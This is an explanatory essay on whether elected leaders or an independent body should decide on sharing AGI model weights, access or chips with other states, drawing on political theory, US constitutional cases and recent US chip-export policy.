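# Who should decide whether to share AGI with other states: elected leaders or an independent body

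## What it means to share AGI with another state, and who might decide

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do practically all intellectual work at least as well as skilled people, though some definitions require more than others. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific assessment with contributors from more than 30 countries, uses the term for a hypothetical system that equals or surpasses human performance on all or almost all cognitive tasks. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) requires only the versatility and proficiency of one well-educated adult, which it divides into ten testable abilities. The stricter definition is more relevant to a government deciding whether to share AGI with a foreign power, because that power would gain the equivalent of as many competent engineers, analysts and programmers as its chips could run.

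The closest existing systems to AGI are frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models currently available. In late 2026 the strongest of them carry out long tasks with little supervision and often finish software jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more. Hendrycks and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-5 a score of 57 out of 100 in October 2025, but that score is out of date because OpenAI has since replaced the model several times. Three American developers (OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind) have a clear lead, so Americans have made most of the decisions about sharing frontier models so far.

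### What a state can share

Training an AI model produces a huge list of numbers called weights, and anyone with a copy of them and enough chips can run the model. Handing over the weights is the fullest form of sharing because the recipient can then use the model for anything, even in secret. According to Just Security, an online journal of national security law, a hostile holder could also modify the model for malicious purposes or study the weights to develop a competing system. In return for sharing, the giver gets goodwill, a stronger ally, and perhaps money or a promise.

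Whoever shares a model's weights has no technical control over the recipient's copy. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), a proposal for matching access to the danger of a system, lists what a developer can do while it hosts a model: monitor usage, limit the rate of requests, revoke access, update safeguards and discontinue the model. Once someone downloads the weights, the developer can do none of these things to that copy, and the new holder can pass it on without the developer's knowledge.

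A copied model gives its holder less of an advantage as freely available models improve. The UK's AI Security Institute compared closed models with open-weight ones, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to download. On cyber tasks, two recent open-weight models performed about as well as the best closed models released four to seven months before them. If that gap holds, an ally that received a model's weights in January would by late summer have little advantage on cyber tasks over anyone using a downloaded model. This is only modestly reassuring, because the copy keeps all its abilities and a recipient of real AGI could spend those months using it to build something better.

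The alternative is to keep the weights and give others remote access to the model. The model stays on computers that the owner controls, and users reach it over a network, usually through an application programming interface (API), which lets one program send requests to another. Shevlane (2022), in *Structured Access*, compared this to a keycard that opens certain rooms of a building. He argued that a model is both information and a tool, and that an owner can lend the tool while keeping the information. A host can end access in minutes, which is impossible once the information has been given away. Hosts sometimes have to act nearly that fast. When a US order cut foreigners off from two of Anthropic's Claude models in June 2026, the government gave the company less than 90 minutes, according to a speaker in the House of Lords debate in Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). However,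 the host cannot take back what users have already got out of the model. Just Security points out that a foreign adversary may be able to extract controlled information through an ordinary web interface, without access to the weights.

A state that shares AGI through remote access can switch it off, which makes sharing safer for that state but less valuable to the recipient, because a ministry or hospital system that depends on a foreign model also depends on the foreign government. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a commentary from the London defence think tank, links the June cut-off to a stronger push in Europe for home-grown models and notes that a group of British companies has announced plans for a sovereign model.

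Licensed transfer is an intermediate form of sharing. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) outlines a US-led partnership in which allies could either use a model through a central API or have it transferred to a licensed company or agency in their own country. The licensed body could adapt the model and offer API access within that country. Local users might get faster responses, and the ally would gain some control. But the weights would be held abroad, and the owner would rely on the licensee to obey the license terms and prevent theft.

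Sharing chips is different because a state that buys them can run any model it has and train its own. The seller's country gains revenue and, according to Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice*, influence over its partners. It can refuse further shipments, but it cannot recover chips it has already delivered without the buyer's cooperation. The buyer cannot copy chips as it can weights, which is an advantage for the seller. Chips also wear out and become outdated.

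Research know-how covers training methods, code, data and what engineers have learned about which approaches fail. It lets the recipient build and improve models by itself, and people can carry it in their heads as easily as in documents. The giver may gain a good deal if the partner has strong researchers and the two pool their work. But the giver cannot take the know-how back, and it is hard to share only part of it. Shevlane argues that a recipient of "how to" information about a dual-use technology either knows too little to use the technology at all or knows enough to use it for harm as well as good.

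The narrowest form of sharing is early access for another state's safety testers, which one government recently cut off and then restored. Britain set up its AI Security Institute in 2023, and leading developers have let it test models before release. The institute's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* says this work is meant to give governments a better understanding of the risks and help developers strengthen their systems. The arrangement is voluntary, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that the institute has no legal power to make a company share a model.

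In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the UK AI Security Institute until US agencies had reviewed them (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). Anthropic had by then launched Mythos 5.1 without giving it to the institute. OpenAI did give the institute GPT-6 Astra before its public release, a government spokesperson told ITPro (*Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*). The institute regained access after 17 days. The British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said he was very confident about testing the latest models. But when a reporter pressed him on whether the deal would last, he said that a country reliant on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (Bloomberg, cited in Stan, 2026, *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic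 models before release*).

### Licences, agreements and treaties

An export control is a law that forbids sending listed goods, software or knowledge to foreigners without the state's permission. An export licence is that permission, given to one exporter for a particular transfer. Suppose an American firm makes a milling machine accurate enough to shape missile parts, and a factory abroad wants to buy one. If the machine is on the control list for that destination, the firm has to apply to the Commerce Department for a licence before shipping it. Officials consider who the buyer is, what the buyer wants the machine for and whether it might end up with somebody else. They can refuse, approve, or approve with conditions.

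Controls on knowledge can also apply inside the country. If a firm shows controlled drawings to a foreign engineer in its own office, US law can treat that as an export. This is how the June 2026 order on the Claude models could cover Anthropic's foreign employees.

A licence permits an exporter to do something without promising anything to another state, and the government that issued it can suspend or revoke it. An executive agreement is a promise between governments. The US president can make one under his constitutional powers or a statute, without the two-thirds Senate vote that the Constitution requires for a treaty. Executive agreements and treaties can be equally binding under international law, so they differ mostly in who had to consent domestically and how easily a later president can withdraw. Other countries have different rules. British ministers negotiate and ratify treaties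 themselves, but they must normally lay them before Parliament first, and the House of Commons can delay ratification.

Sharing AGI might involve a treaty that promises an ally access, an executive agreement on the technical terms, and licences for each shipment of chips. The government might also use none of these and instead send companies a request, as the White House did with OpenAI and Anthropic in September.

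### Four possible deciders

Unless the law requires otherwise, the company that owns a model decides who can use it and can withhold it altogether. RUSI describes the resulting standards as fragmented and ad hoc, with each developer setting its own tiers of access for its own groups of users. A company answers to its shareholders and to the courts. Voters in its home country have no direct control over it, and foreign governments have even less influence.

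The elected executive is a president, or a prime minister and cabinet, together with the departments they direct. In the United States it has recently taken over much of the companies' role. *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) reported that by July 2026 the Trump administration was dictating which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. In August the administration reportedly finalised a "voluntary framework" for frontier models and declined to publish it. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, by Adam Conner for the left-leaning think tank Center for American Progress, argues that this amounts to licensing without explicit authority from Congress. The think tank opposes the administration and the piece is advocacy, but the framework is in fact secret, and this bears directly on sharing. Conner's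 October follow-up, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), lists whether the framework rules out sharing models with other governments among the things outsiders do not know.

A legislature can write the rules that the executive must follow. Through legislative review, it can also block individual transfers during a set period after the executive proposes or approves them. The Center for American Progress wants Congress to give the president a clear but temporary power to restrict a model, subject to disclosure, court review and possibly reversal by Congress. The European Union has already put some of its access rules into law. RUSI explains that the AI Act lets the EU's AI Office demand information about general-purpose models and evaluate them, under articles that anyone can read.

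An independent body is a public body that elected leaders cannot instruct in individual cases and whose members they cannot dismiss at will. A law delegates to it a decision that elected leaders would otherwise make. Britain's AI Security Institute, which tests AI systems, is a directorate of a government department under a minister, so it is not independent in this sense.

Independence usually depends on several protections together. Members serve fixed terms, often staggered so that no one government picks them all. Leaders can dismiss them only for causes named in law, such as neglect of duty or misconduct, and not for decisions the leaders dislike. Ministers may set general policy but may not tell the body how to decide a particular application. A fixed term does little to protect independence if the president can dismiss members at will, because they will then keep the president's wishes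 in mind. Real bodies have these protections to different extents, so some are more independent than others.

Elected leaders may still keep an override, a legal power to reverse the independent body's decision in a single case. This differs from an instruction, with which a minister settles the matter before the body has made its own decision, so the public may never learn what the body would have decided. With an override, the body decides first, and if it publishes its decision, leaders who want a different result have to reverse it publicly and take responsibility for doing so.

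The question is which of these four should decide whether another state may use AGI, hold its weights or buy the chips that run it, and whether one of them has to make all three decisions. One view is that these are foreign policy choices and belong to elected leaders alone. Another is that people whom leaders cannot pressure could do at least part of the work. RUSI asks who sets today's access tiers, "on what published criteria, and with what recourse". Much the same can be asked of older decisions about atomic secrets, uranium, air routes, dollars and arms. What matters here in each case is who sets the rule, who applies it and who can reverse the result. The power to reverse a decision to share weights or know-how is useful only if someone can use it before the transfer goes through.

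## The argument that elected leaders must decide

People who want elected leaders to keep these decisions can make their case in four steps:

1. Sharing AGI with another state is an act of foreign policy.
2. Foreign policy must be made by people whom voters can remove.
3. Voters cannot remove the members of an independent body in that way.
4. So an independent body may not decide whether to share AGI.

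Britain's High Court reasoned similarly in 2025, when campaigners asked it to stop exports of F-35 parts that could reach Israel. The conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who rejects it has to reject or narrow one of them. Centuries of writing support the second premise, but that writing is about armies, treaties and arms sales, so applying it to AGI takes some judgement.

Premise 2 is better read as requiring that people whom voters can remove control foreign policy decisions, not that ministers make every decision themselves. Officials decide many export licences, and few people object, because a minister can instruct the official and voters can remove the minister. An independent body differs from a licensing office because no elected politician can tell it how to decide a particular case.

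### Is sharing AGI foreign policy?

Sharing AGI with another state could change how strong that state is, and other states would respond to the change. This is a better reason for accepting premise 1 than the early definition of foreign policy that the English philosopher John Locke gave in his *Second Treatise of Government* (1690). Locke called the power to conduct foreign policy the federative power, and said it covers war and peace, leagues and alliances, and every transaction with people and communities outside the commonwealth. Sharing AGI clearly falls under that definition, but so does ordinary trade, such as selling tractors to another state.

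The usual objection is that some sharing questions are technical, such as whether a foreign intelligence service could copy the weights from an ally's data centre, whether the model gives real help to somebody building a biological weapon, and whether a buyer's chips are still in the building where the buyer promised to keep them. The answers do not depend on how much the government values the ally. Engineers and inspectors can answer these questions better than ministers can, and a minister who badly wants the deal has a reason to prefer answers that support it.

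A defender of premise 1 can reply that technical findings never settle whether to share. Suppose inspectors estimate that a hostile intelligence service has a one-in-ten chance of stealing the model's weights from the ally's site within a year. Whether to run that risk depends on what the alliance is worth, what the hostile service would do with the model, and what the ally is offering. How much security is enough is also a political choice.

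This reply is right about the choice, but the one-in-ten estimate is not itself a foreign policy decision. Premise 1 therefore holds for the decision as a whole but not for some of the findings that go into it. A legislature could give such a finding legal force, for example by forbidding any transfer of weights to a site that inspectors have not certified. The inspectors could then block a deal, but they would be applying a rule that elected legislators chose.

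### Locke and Hamilton on who should conduct foreign policy

Locke thought that citizens of one country live under common laws, while countries remain in a state of nature towards each other, with no authority above them. A legislature can write laws for its own subjects in advance because the laws direct what they do. But dealings with foreigners depend on what they do, and their plans and interests change. He concluded that standing laws are a poor guide to foreign policy and that a country must leave much of it to the prudence of whoever conducts it.

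Locke also explained why the executive should hold this power. Enforcing the law at home and protecting the country abroad are different tasks, but both need the force of the whole society. He expected that dividing command of that force between people who could act separately would sooner or later cause disorder and ruin.

Both points apply to AGI. A law passed in January that lists which allies may hold the weights could be out of date by June if one of those governments has fallen. An independent board might cut off an ally's access in the same week the president asks it for troops.

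However, these are reasons for discretion and a single command, and neither depends on the executive being elected. The English executive in Locke's time was a king. In his next chapter, Locke also made the federative power subordinate to the legislature, which could take it back and punish its misuse. He supports giving foreign policy to someone who can act quickly and coherently, which is only part of what premise 2 requires.

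In *The Federalist 70* (1788), one of the essays he co-wrote to urge New Yorkers to ratify the US Constitution, Alexander Hamilton argued that one person acts with more decision, secrecy and speed than a group can. He also argued that when several people share executive power, the public often cannot tell who was responsible for a bad decision, and so cannot punish the right person. He gave the example of New York, where the governor shared the power of appointment with a council. After some scandalous appointments, the governor blamed the council, and the council blamed the governor for nominating those people.

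The same thing could happen with AGI. Suppose an independent board approves a transfer of weights to an ally, and a thief then steals them from the ally. The president can blame the board, and the board can say that it applied the criteria Congress wrote. Voters who are angry about the loss may not know whom to vote against. This is the most persuasive of the historical grounds for premise 2, because it explains why voters need to know who made a decision in order to remove them at an election.

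In *Federalist, no. 75*, Hamilton defended the requirement that the Senate consent to treaties. He called it "utterly unsafe and improper" to give an elected president the whole power of making them. He argued that a king has too much at stake in his own country for a foreign power to bribe him easily. But a president of moderate means, who expects to be a private citizen again in a few years, might betray the country's interests for money or for foreign help with his own career.

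That worry is serious with AGI because permission to hold the weights might be worth more to a foreign government than anything else a president could grant, and that government could reward the president personally for it.

### What the US Supreme Court has decided

Three American cases come up often in arguments about who controls foreign policy. The first began in 1934, when Congress passed a resolution that let the president ban arms sales to Bolivia and Paraguay, which were fighting over the Chaco region, if he found that a ban might help restore peace. Franklin Roosevelt imposed the ban the same day. Prosecutors later charged the Curtiss-Wright company and others with conspiring to sell fifteen machine guns to Bolivia. The defendants argued that Congress had unlawfully handed its lawmaking power to the president.

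In *United States v. Curtiss-Wright Export Corp* (1936), Justice George Sutherland, writing for the Supreme Court, rejected that defence and went much further than the case required. He described the president as the "sole organ" of the federal government in international relations, whose power there does not depend on an act of Congress. He wrote that the president has diplomats and confidential sources, and that disclosing what they learn too early can do harm. He recalled that George Washington had refused to show the House of Representatives his papers on the Jay Treaty with Britain. The Court used the argument about secret information again in 1948, in the Waterman case on international air routes.

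*Curtiss-Wright* looks a lot like a modern dispute over AI chips, since a statute let the executive forbid exports of a strategic good and gave it few criteria for doing so. But Roosevelt was using a power that Congress had given him. The constitutional scholar Louis Fisher recounts in *Sources and Limits for Presidential Power* that Robert Jackson, who later joined the Court, called the opinion "a Christmas present to the President" in 1941. Jackson thought the Court had granted a larger power over foreign affairs than the government had really asked for.

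Jackson had a chance to set limits in the Supreme Court's *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952). President Harry Truman had seized the country's steel mills during the Korean War to prevent a strike from stopping production, and the Court ruled against him. Jackson, in his concurring opinion in *Youngstown*, sorted presidential acts by their relation to what Congress has done:

- When Congress has authorised the act, the president's power is at its greatest.
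- When Congress has neither granted nor denied the power, the president acts in a "zone of twilight" where the two may share authority.
- When the act goes against the will of Congress, the president's power is at its lowest and he can rely only on powers that the Constitution gives to him alone.

If Congress passed a law allowing the president to share AGI weights with treaty allies, a transfer to one of them would be in the first group. If Congress forbade all transfers of weights, any transfer by the president would be in the third. The Trump administration's unpublished framework for frontier models is probably in the twilight zone, if the Center for American Progress is right that Congress never explicitly authorised it.

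In the third case, *Zivotofsky v. Kerry*, the Supreme Court (2015) sided with the executive against Congress. Congress had passed a law entitling American citizens born in Jerusalem to have "Israel" recorded as their place of birth in their passports. The executive refused to do this because the US did not then recognise any country's sovereignty over the city. The majority held that the country must speak with one voice about which foreign governments it recognises, and that only the president can provide that voice. The Congressional Research Service's *Zivotofsky v. Kerry*, a briefing for legislators, notes that the Court had never before struck down an act of Congress for invading the president's powers in foreign affairs.

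Government lawyers had asked for much more, claiming that the president has exclusive authority over diplomatic relations and most other foreign affairs. They quoted the "sole organ" passage from a 1936 decision. The Supreme Court declined to go that far and noted that the passage had not been necessary to that decision. It added that Congress regulates foreign commerce and can embargo a country whose government the president has recognised. Dorf (2015), in *Zivotofsky May Be Remembered as Limiting Exclusive Presidential Power*, predicted on the day of the ruling that it might eventually count as a victory for Congress.

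Selling chips or remote access to a model abroad is foreign commerce, so the cases give Congress a strong claim to write the rules for sharing AGI, while the president negotiates and speaks for the country. The justices did not have to decide in any of the three cases whether Congress may give part of a foreign policy decision to an independent body. The cases support premise 2 only in that they divide foreign policy between two elected branches.

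### Access as something to trade

Access to AGI is also valuable in negotiations, which is a practical reason to keep the decision with elected leaders. For example, an ally might want remote access for its ministries now and a licensed copy of the weights in two years. The United States might want a long lease on an air base, the ally's vote for United Nations sanctions, and a limit on the ally's long-range missiles. The president could offer remote access in return for the base and the vote, and withhold the weights until inspectors confirmed the missile limit. If the ally refused one item, the president could change the terms for another.

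An independent board could not trade access to AGI for something like an air base, because that requires authority over both. Its statute might tell it to consider whether an ally can protect the weights and whether the model is dangerous in the ally's hands, but it would have no authority to accept a base in return. If the board refused access, the president would have nothing to offer, and if it granted access on the merits, the ally would get what it wanted without giving anything up.

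*Bureaucrats or Politicians?* (Alesina and Tabellini, 2003) reaches a similar conclusion from a general model of government. It finds that politicians are usually the better choice when a policy has to be bundled with others or when the losers need compensation. The Supreme Court majority in *Zivotofsky* made a related point about credibility, that foreign negotiators must be able to see that the president speaks for the country on the matter under discussion, but it was writing only about the recognition of foreign states.

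The bargaining argument is good, but it does not show that the president needs complete freedom. American presidents already negotiate treaties that the Senate may reject and promise money that Congress may refuse to appropriate, and foreign governments still make agreements with them. A limit can even help, because a negotiator who can truthfully say that the law forbids sending weights to an uncertified site does not have to argue about it. The argument rules out a board that grants access on its own authority, but it allows a security requirement that the president cannot waive in a bargain. Such a requirement would be most useful when the other side offered something very attractive, because the president would then be most tempted to overlook a badly protected data centre.

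### Legislatures, secrecy and foreigners

Premise 2 supports legislatures as much as executives, since voters can remove both. Supporters of the executive reply that a legislature is too slow and cannot keep secrets. Hamilton made this complaint about the House of Representatives, which he thought too large and too changeable to help make treaties. The reply is convincing when a government has to cut off access because somebody is stealing a model, or when negotiations are under way. It is much weaker when the decision is whether to hand over weights, because officials would need months to prepare the transfer and could not undo it. Hamilton also wrote that quick decisions in a legislature do harm more often than good. The argument against independent bodies therefore does not settle whether the president or Congress should decide.

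Secrecy is a bigger problem for premise 2. Voters cannot punish a decision they never hear about. Jackson complained that a president's conduct of foreign affairs "often even is unknown", and outsiders likewise cannot read the unpublished August 2026 framework. The confidentiality that Sutherland gave as a reason for trusting the president also makes it harder for voters to judge him. An American president in a second term also cannot stand again, so voters can punish only his party.

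Defenders of premise 2 can reply that voters can judge results even when they cannot see the reasoning, and that legislative committees can read secret papers on voters' behalf. A stronger reply is that an independent board would also have to work with secret intelligence, and might publish no more than the White House does. Secrecy therefore weakens the case for elected leaders without improving the case for an independent body, unless the law makes that body publish its decisions and as much of its reasoning as it safely can.

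The decision whether to share AGI would affect people abroad who cannot vote for the American president, Congress or anyone who appoints a board. Patients in an allied country may depend on a hospital system that runs on the model, and people in a third country may live next to a hostile state that has received the weights. If a decision is legitimate only when the people it affects can remove whoever made it, no American institution could legitimately decide whether to share AGI.

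However, the political philosopher Philip Pettit (2002) argues in *Two-dimensional Democracy and the International Domain* that democracy needs both elections and ways for people to contest what their government does, such as an independent judiciary. A state could offer foreigners something similar by telling an ally why it intends to end access and, except in an emergency, letting the ally reply before the cut-off. A president or a board could do this, but a board that applies published criteria would find it easier to explain its decision than a president who was using the cut-off as a threat.

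### Can a body be answerable at one remove?

Premise 3 is literally true of an independent body as the first section defined it. The objection is that voters can control a body without being able to dismiss its members. A legislature writes the body's statute, sets its goals and can abolish it. Elected leaders may also keep the power to override its decisions. Pettit (2004), in *Depoliticizing Democracy*, calls parliaments' control over electoral commissions "hands-off". Commissioners draw voting districts without instructions from politicians, but they must justify the result under guidelines that all parties have accepted, and parliament keeps ultimate control.

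Hamilton's position gives this objection some support. He wanted the Senate to share the treaty power with the president, and until 1913 elected state legislatures, rather than voters, chose senators for six-year terms. Hamilton evidently did not think that everyone with a say in foreign policy had to be directly elected.

The reply draws on his complaint about blame. Alesina and Tabellini cite the political scientist Morris Fiorina, who argued that politicians delegate partly to take credit for an agency's successes and blame it for failures. Abolition is also far too blunt a form of control. Congress is unlikely to repeal a statute, over a possible presidential veto, in response to one decision about one ally. The members' independence also depends on protection from dismissal, and in 2026 the Supreme Court ruled on how far American law can provide it.

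Letting leaders override the board, but only openly, answers most of this reply. Even a president who lets the board's refusal stand shares responsibility for it, because he could have overridden it.

Elected leaders can override an independent body's refusal much more effectively than its approval, because nobody can recall model weights that an ally has already copied. Leaders therefore keep more control if the body can only refuse transfers, or can only certify that a site is secure, than if it can authorise a transfer. A body with the power to approve would need a waiting period in which leaders could stop the transfer.

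The argument succeeds against an independent body that has the final word on who receives AGI, but not against one that publicly applies a rule made by elected officials while those officials can still change the result.

### When delegation makes sense

A legislature may be entitled to delegate a decision and still be unwise to do so. In *Unelected Power*, Paul Tucker, a former deputy governor of the Bank of England, set out conditions for delegating to independent agencies. Three are especially relevant here. The legislature must be able to state a goal and monitor whether the agency meets it, the public purpose must be settled, and politicians must have real difficulty committing to it themselves. Tucker developed these conditions largely with central banks in mind. A central bank can pursue a published inflation target, most people agree that inflation should be low, and politicians facing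 an election may be tempted to let it rise.

The model in *Bureaucrats or Politicians?* helps explain why the goal has to be clear and stable. Alesina and Tabellini assume that politicians want to be re-elected and that bureaucrats want a reputation for ability, which will help their careers. The public cares about an outcome *y* = *θ* + *a*, where *θ* is the decision-maker's ability and *a* is effort. People observe the outcome but cannot tell how much of it came from ability and how much from effort. Effort becomes more burdensome as it increases, and the decision-maker chooses how much to exert before knowing their own ability.

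For the bureaucrat, an extra unit of effort raises both the outcome and other people's estimate of the bureaucrat's ability by one unit. The bureaucrat therefore works until the marginal disutility of effort equals 1. The politician cares only about reaching the outcome that voters would expect from an average replacement. A little more effort raises the chance of doing so by 1/(*σ*√(2π)) per unit, where *σ* measures how widely ability varies. When ability varies a lot, effort is less likely to decide the election, so the politician works less hard. This is the formal reason for giving specialist bureaucrats highly technical tasks, such as testing whether somebody could steal the weights.

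The result is different when the public may change its mind. Suppose the public could want either of two goals, and nobody knows in advance which. A bureaucrat's mandate has to be written beforehand, so the best mandate sets the more likely goal, and the bureaucrat puts all their effort into it. If the public turns out to want the other goal, that effort is wasted, whereas a politician can respond to the change. Alesina and Tabellini give the example of foreign policy, where American preferences shifted after the attacks of September 11, 2001.

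The same could easily happen with sharing AGI. Congress might tell an agency to minimise the risk of theft, and the agency might do this very well by refusing almost everyone. If a rival then offered its own AGI to the same allies, Americans might decide that keeping those allies close was worth more risk, but the agency would go on refusing. An instruction to share AGI "when it serves the national interest" would avoid this problem, but it is too vague for anyone to monitor. Under Tucker's first two conditions, then, elected leaders should continue to choose the recipients. A narrower task, such as checking sites against a security standard, comes much closer to meeting those conditions.

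Monitoring is a problem whoever decides. In the model, both the politician and the bureaucrat make less effort when the outcome also depends on luck. Poor monitoring is therefore a reason to publish more about both rather than to prefer either.

The commitment problem offers better support for an independent body. Politicians can make a promise sincerely and later find that they would gain by breaking it. Other people know this, so they do not rely on the promise. Giandomenico Majone, a political scientist who studied European regulation, was one of the main writers on this problem. Majone (2000) argued that growing political influence over the European Commission was making its regulatory commitments less credible, and recommended giving more power to independent agencies. Majone (1998) had acknowledged that delegating important policy powers to such institutions raises new problems of democratic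 legitimacy.

A country that shares AGI by remote access has this commitment problem. Allies will hesitate to rely on its model if a president can switch it off during a trade dispute, and the events of June and September 2026 gave them reason to. A promise of continued access would be more credible if an independent body had to confirm that there were legal grounds for ending it. A promise never to give model weights to a certain kind of government might also need protection from a leader who wanted a quick deal.

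But sometimes a country should be able to break its promise. If a coup replaced a friendly government, few Americans would want a board to protect that country's access while the board collected evidence. Access is also useful in bargaining partly because leaders can end it. Alesina and Tabellini accept that commitment may be valuable in foreign policy, but observe that politicians always choose at least the general strategy. Commitment is a reason to delegate parts of how an agreement is run once it is made, with an exception for emergencies, but it is not a reason to delegate the choice of which states to make it with.

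Pettit supports delegation because politicians sometimes have an interest in the answer, which makes them poor judges. A party in power should not draw electoral boundaries, since it will want to draw them in its own favour. He adds cases where public anger, moral ideals or a well-organised lobby can push politicians away from the common good. In criminal sentencing, for example, a single horrific crime by a released prisoner can destroy support for a policy that was working well. He would give such decisions to a body at arm's length from politicians, while parliament keeps ultimate control.

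Some of these pressures would affect decisions about AGI. A chip maker with a large foreign order will lobby harder for a licence than the public will lobby against it, because the company has a lot to gain and each member of the public bears only a little of the added risk. One spy scandal could turn voters against an ally whose data centres were secure. These are reasons to protect security findings from political pressure. They are weaker reasons to take the choice of allies away from elected leaders, because Pettit's examples are domestic and he assumes that people can recognise the relevant public reasons when they debate them. Disagreements about allies and rivals are often about what the country's interests are.

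Alesina and Tabellini also favour bureaucrats when small, powerful groups have a lot at stake, at least where the legal system keeps corruption under control. But in their model bureaucrats work hard because they want to impress future employers, including private companies. The people best qualified to judge whether an AGI model is safe to send abroad are likely to come from the companies that build such models, and many of them will hope to go back. A fixed term would protect them if they displeased the president, but they would need another job when it ended.

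## AI chip exports: a licence from the executive, and Congress's attempt to review it

The United States already has a legal system for deciding which countries may buy the chips that would run AGI, and the elected executive controls nearly all of it. Congress created the current version in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets the executive list sensitive goods, software and technology and require a licence to export them. Between January 2025 and November 2026, two administrations used these powers to announce a worldwide scheme for AI chips, drop it, open sales to China and tighten the rules again, all without needing a vote in Congress.

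### How a licence application moves through the government

A company that wants to ship a controlled chip applies to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which is part of the Commerce Department. An executive order that President Bill Clinton signed in 1995 sets out most of what happens next:

1. BIS has nine days to refer the application to the departments of State, Defense and Energy. They have 30 days to recommend approval or refusal, and a department that misses the deadline counts as having no objection.
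2. If the departments disagree, the application goes to the Operating Committee for Export Policy, a group of officials from all four. The chair, who comes from Commerce, hears the others and decides most cases alone.
3. A department that dislikes the chair's decision can appeal within five days to a committee of assistant secretaries, who decide by majority vote.
4. The next appeal is to a board of cabinet secretaries, who also vote.
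5. A department that loses there can take the case to the president, whose decision is final.

Each application should be settled or referred to the president within 90 days. Very few reach the president.

No independent body handles any step of the process. The Senate must confirm the under secretary who runs BIS, but the president can dismiss that official at any time. The same is true of the secretaries who run the other departments.

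The departments check one another. Suppose Commerce wants to approve a large sale to a foreign data centre, but Energy's engineers think the operator could not keep out a hostile intelligence service. Energy can take its objection to the president. The president can still decide that the sale matters more than the risk, and nobody has to publish the engineers' findings.

Outsiders have few ways to intervene. Most federal agencies must publish a proposed rule and consider comments before they adopt it, and people harmed by the rule can ask a court whether the agency acted reasonably. The Export Control Reform Act exempts export controls from both the comment process and this kind of court review. BIS often invites comments anyway, but it can put the rule into force first. If BIS denies a company a licence, the company can appeal to the under secretary who runs BIS. It can sue only on narrow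 grounds, for example that officials violated the Constitution or exceeded the powers Congress gave them. The Act also keeps licence applications confidential, although Commerce must show them to certain congressional committees on request.

The case for these exemptions is that months of public comment on a planned chip ban would give buyers time to stockpile, and that the evidence against a buyer may be classified. But they also remove the usual checks on careless decisions, so the legitimacy of chip licensing depends heavily on voters and Congress finding out what the executive has done.

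### The AI Diffusion Rule

BIS issued the AI Diffusion Rule in January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration. It sorted countries into three tiers. The United States and 18 allies and partners, including Britain, Germany and Japan, could buy advanced chips with few restrictions. China, Russia and other countries under a US arms embargo could buy almost none. Most countries were in the middle tier. Each of them had a cap on the computing power it could import, equal to about 50,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips over several years, though approved buyers could get more.

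The rule also put model weights on the control list for the first time. It covered the weights of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, unless those weights were published for anyone to download. This control is the closest the United States has come to a general rule on sharing the weights of something like AGI.

The rule lasted four months. In May 2025, after protests from industry and US allies, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule and would write a replacement, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a client briefing by the law firm Morrison Foerster. BIS did not formally rescind most of the rule until November 2026, and in the meantime companies could not be sure which parts still applied. The rescission also removed the control list's entry for model weights, although the government can still tell an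 individual company, through an "is informed" letter, that a particular export needs a licence.

The old administration issued a rule for the whole world days before leaving office, and the new one set it aside with an announcement. A supporter of elected control could accept this, since voters had chosen the president who changed the policy. But a foreign government that had begun planning its data centres around the tiers had to start again. A rule that a new president can drop this easily gives allies little reason to rely on American AGI.

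### Selling the H200 to China

In April 2025, the Trump administration banned sales to China of Nvidia's H20 chip, which Nvidia had designed to fall just under the existing limits. It reversed the ban a few months later, and in December it announced that it would also allow sales of the far more powerful H200 and a similar chip from AMD. In *Congress Enters the Chip Wars*, Khawam (2026) describes this as a break with a long-standing American position that national security controls are not negotiable.

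BIS issued its rule in January 2026, after the administration had announced the decision. Officials had previously worked from a "presumption of denial", refusing an application unless there was a strong reason to grant it. Under the new rule, they would consider each application case by case. Exporters had to certify, among other things, that their Chinese customers had procedures to keep the chips from the Chinese military. Total shipments of each chip could not exceed half of its US sales. Khawam notes that even with this cap, China could buy the equivalent of nearly 900,000 H200s, about twice what Chinese factories were expected to produce in 2026.

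The Treasury takes 25 per cent. The Constitution forbids taxes on exports, which is probably why the government collects the money as a tariff on chips whose final destination is China. Khawam reports that critics question whether even this arrangement is legal. The payment also gives the government a financial interest in approving licences, an interest that an independent board with a security mandate would not have.

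David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, said the administration favoured selling because the United States keeps some leverage over Chinese AI companies if they run on American chips. A ban, he argued, would give the market to Huawei and other Chinese chipmakers and fund their research. This is a serious argument about strategy, and it depends on predictions that nobody, including inspectors, can check in advance, such as how fast Huawei would improve with and without American competition. Those who argue for leaving the decision to elected leaders think politicians should make this kind of judgement.

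The certifications, however, raise a factual question about whether a seller can tell where a chip has gone. Janet Egan and James Sanders of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, concluded that officials would find it very hard to verify buyers' promises, because buyers can redirect chips once they are inside China. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick defended the terms and told Congress that Nvidia "must live with" them. The people who wrote the safeguards and those who judged them adequate all worked for an administration that had already announced the sales.

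The public learned how BIS had used the new policy only because a congressional committee published the records. Reuters' *US Approved Nearly 900,000 AI Chips Sales To China In Six Months* (2026) reported the approvals in November. Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026) gave the total as 879,868 chips, out of 3.4 million that companies had asked to send. The approvals included 150,000 chips for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba. Both companies are on the Defense Department's 2026 list of alleged Chinese military companies, though the department added some approved buyers to that list only after BIS had cleared their licences.

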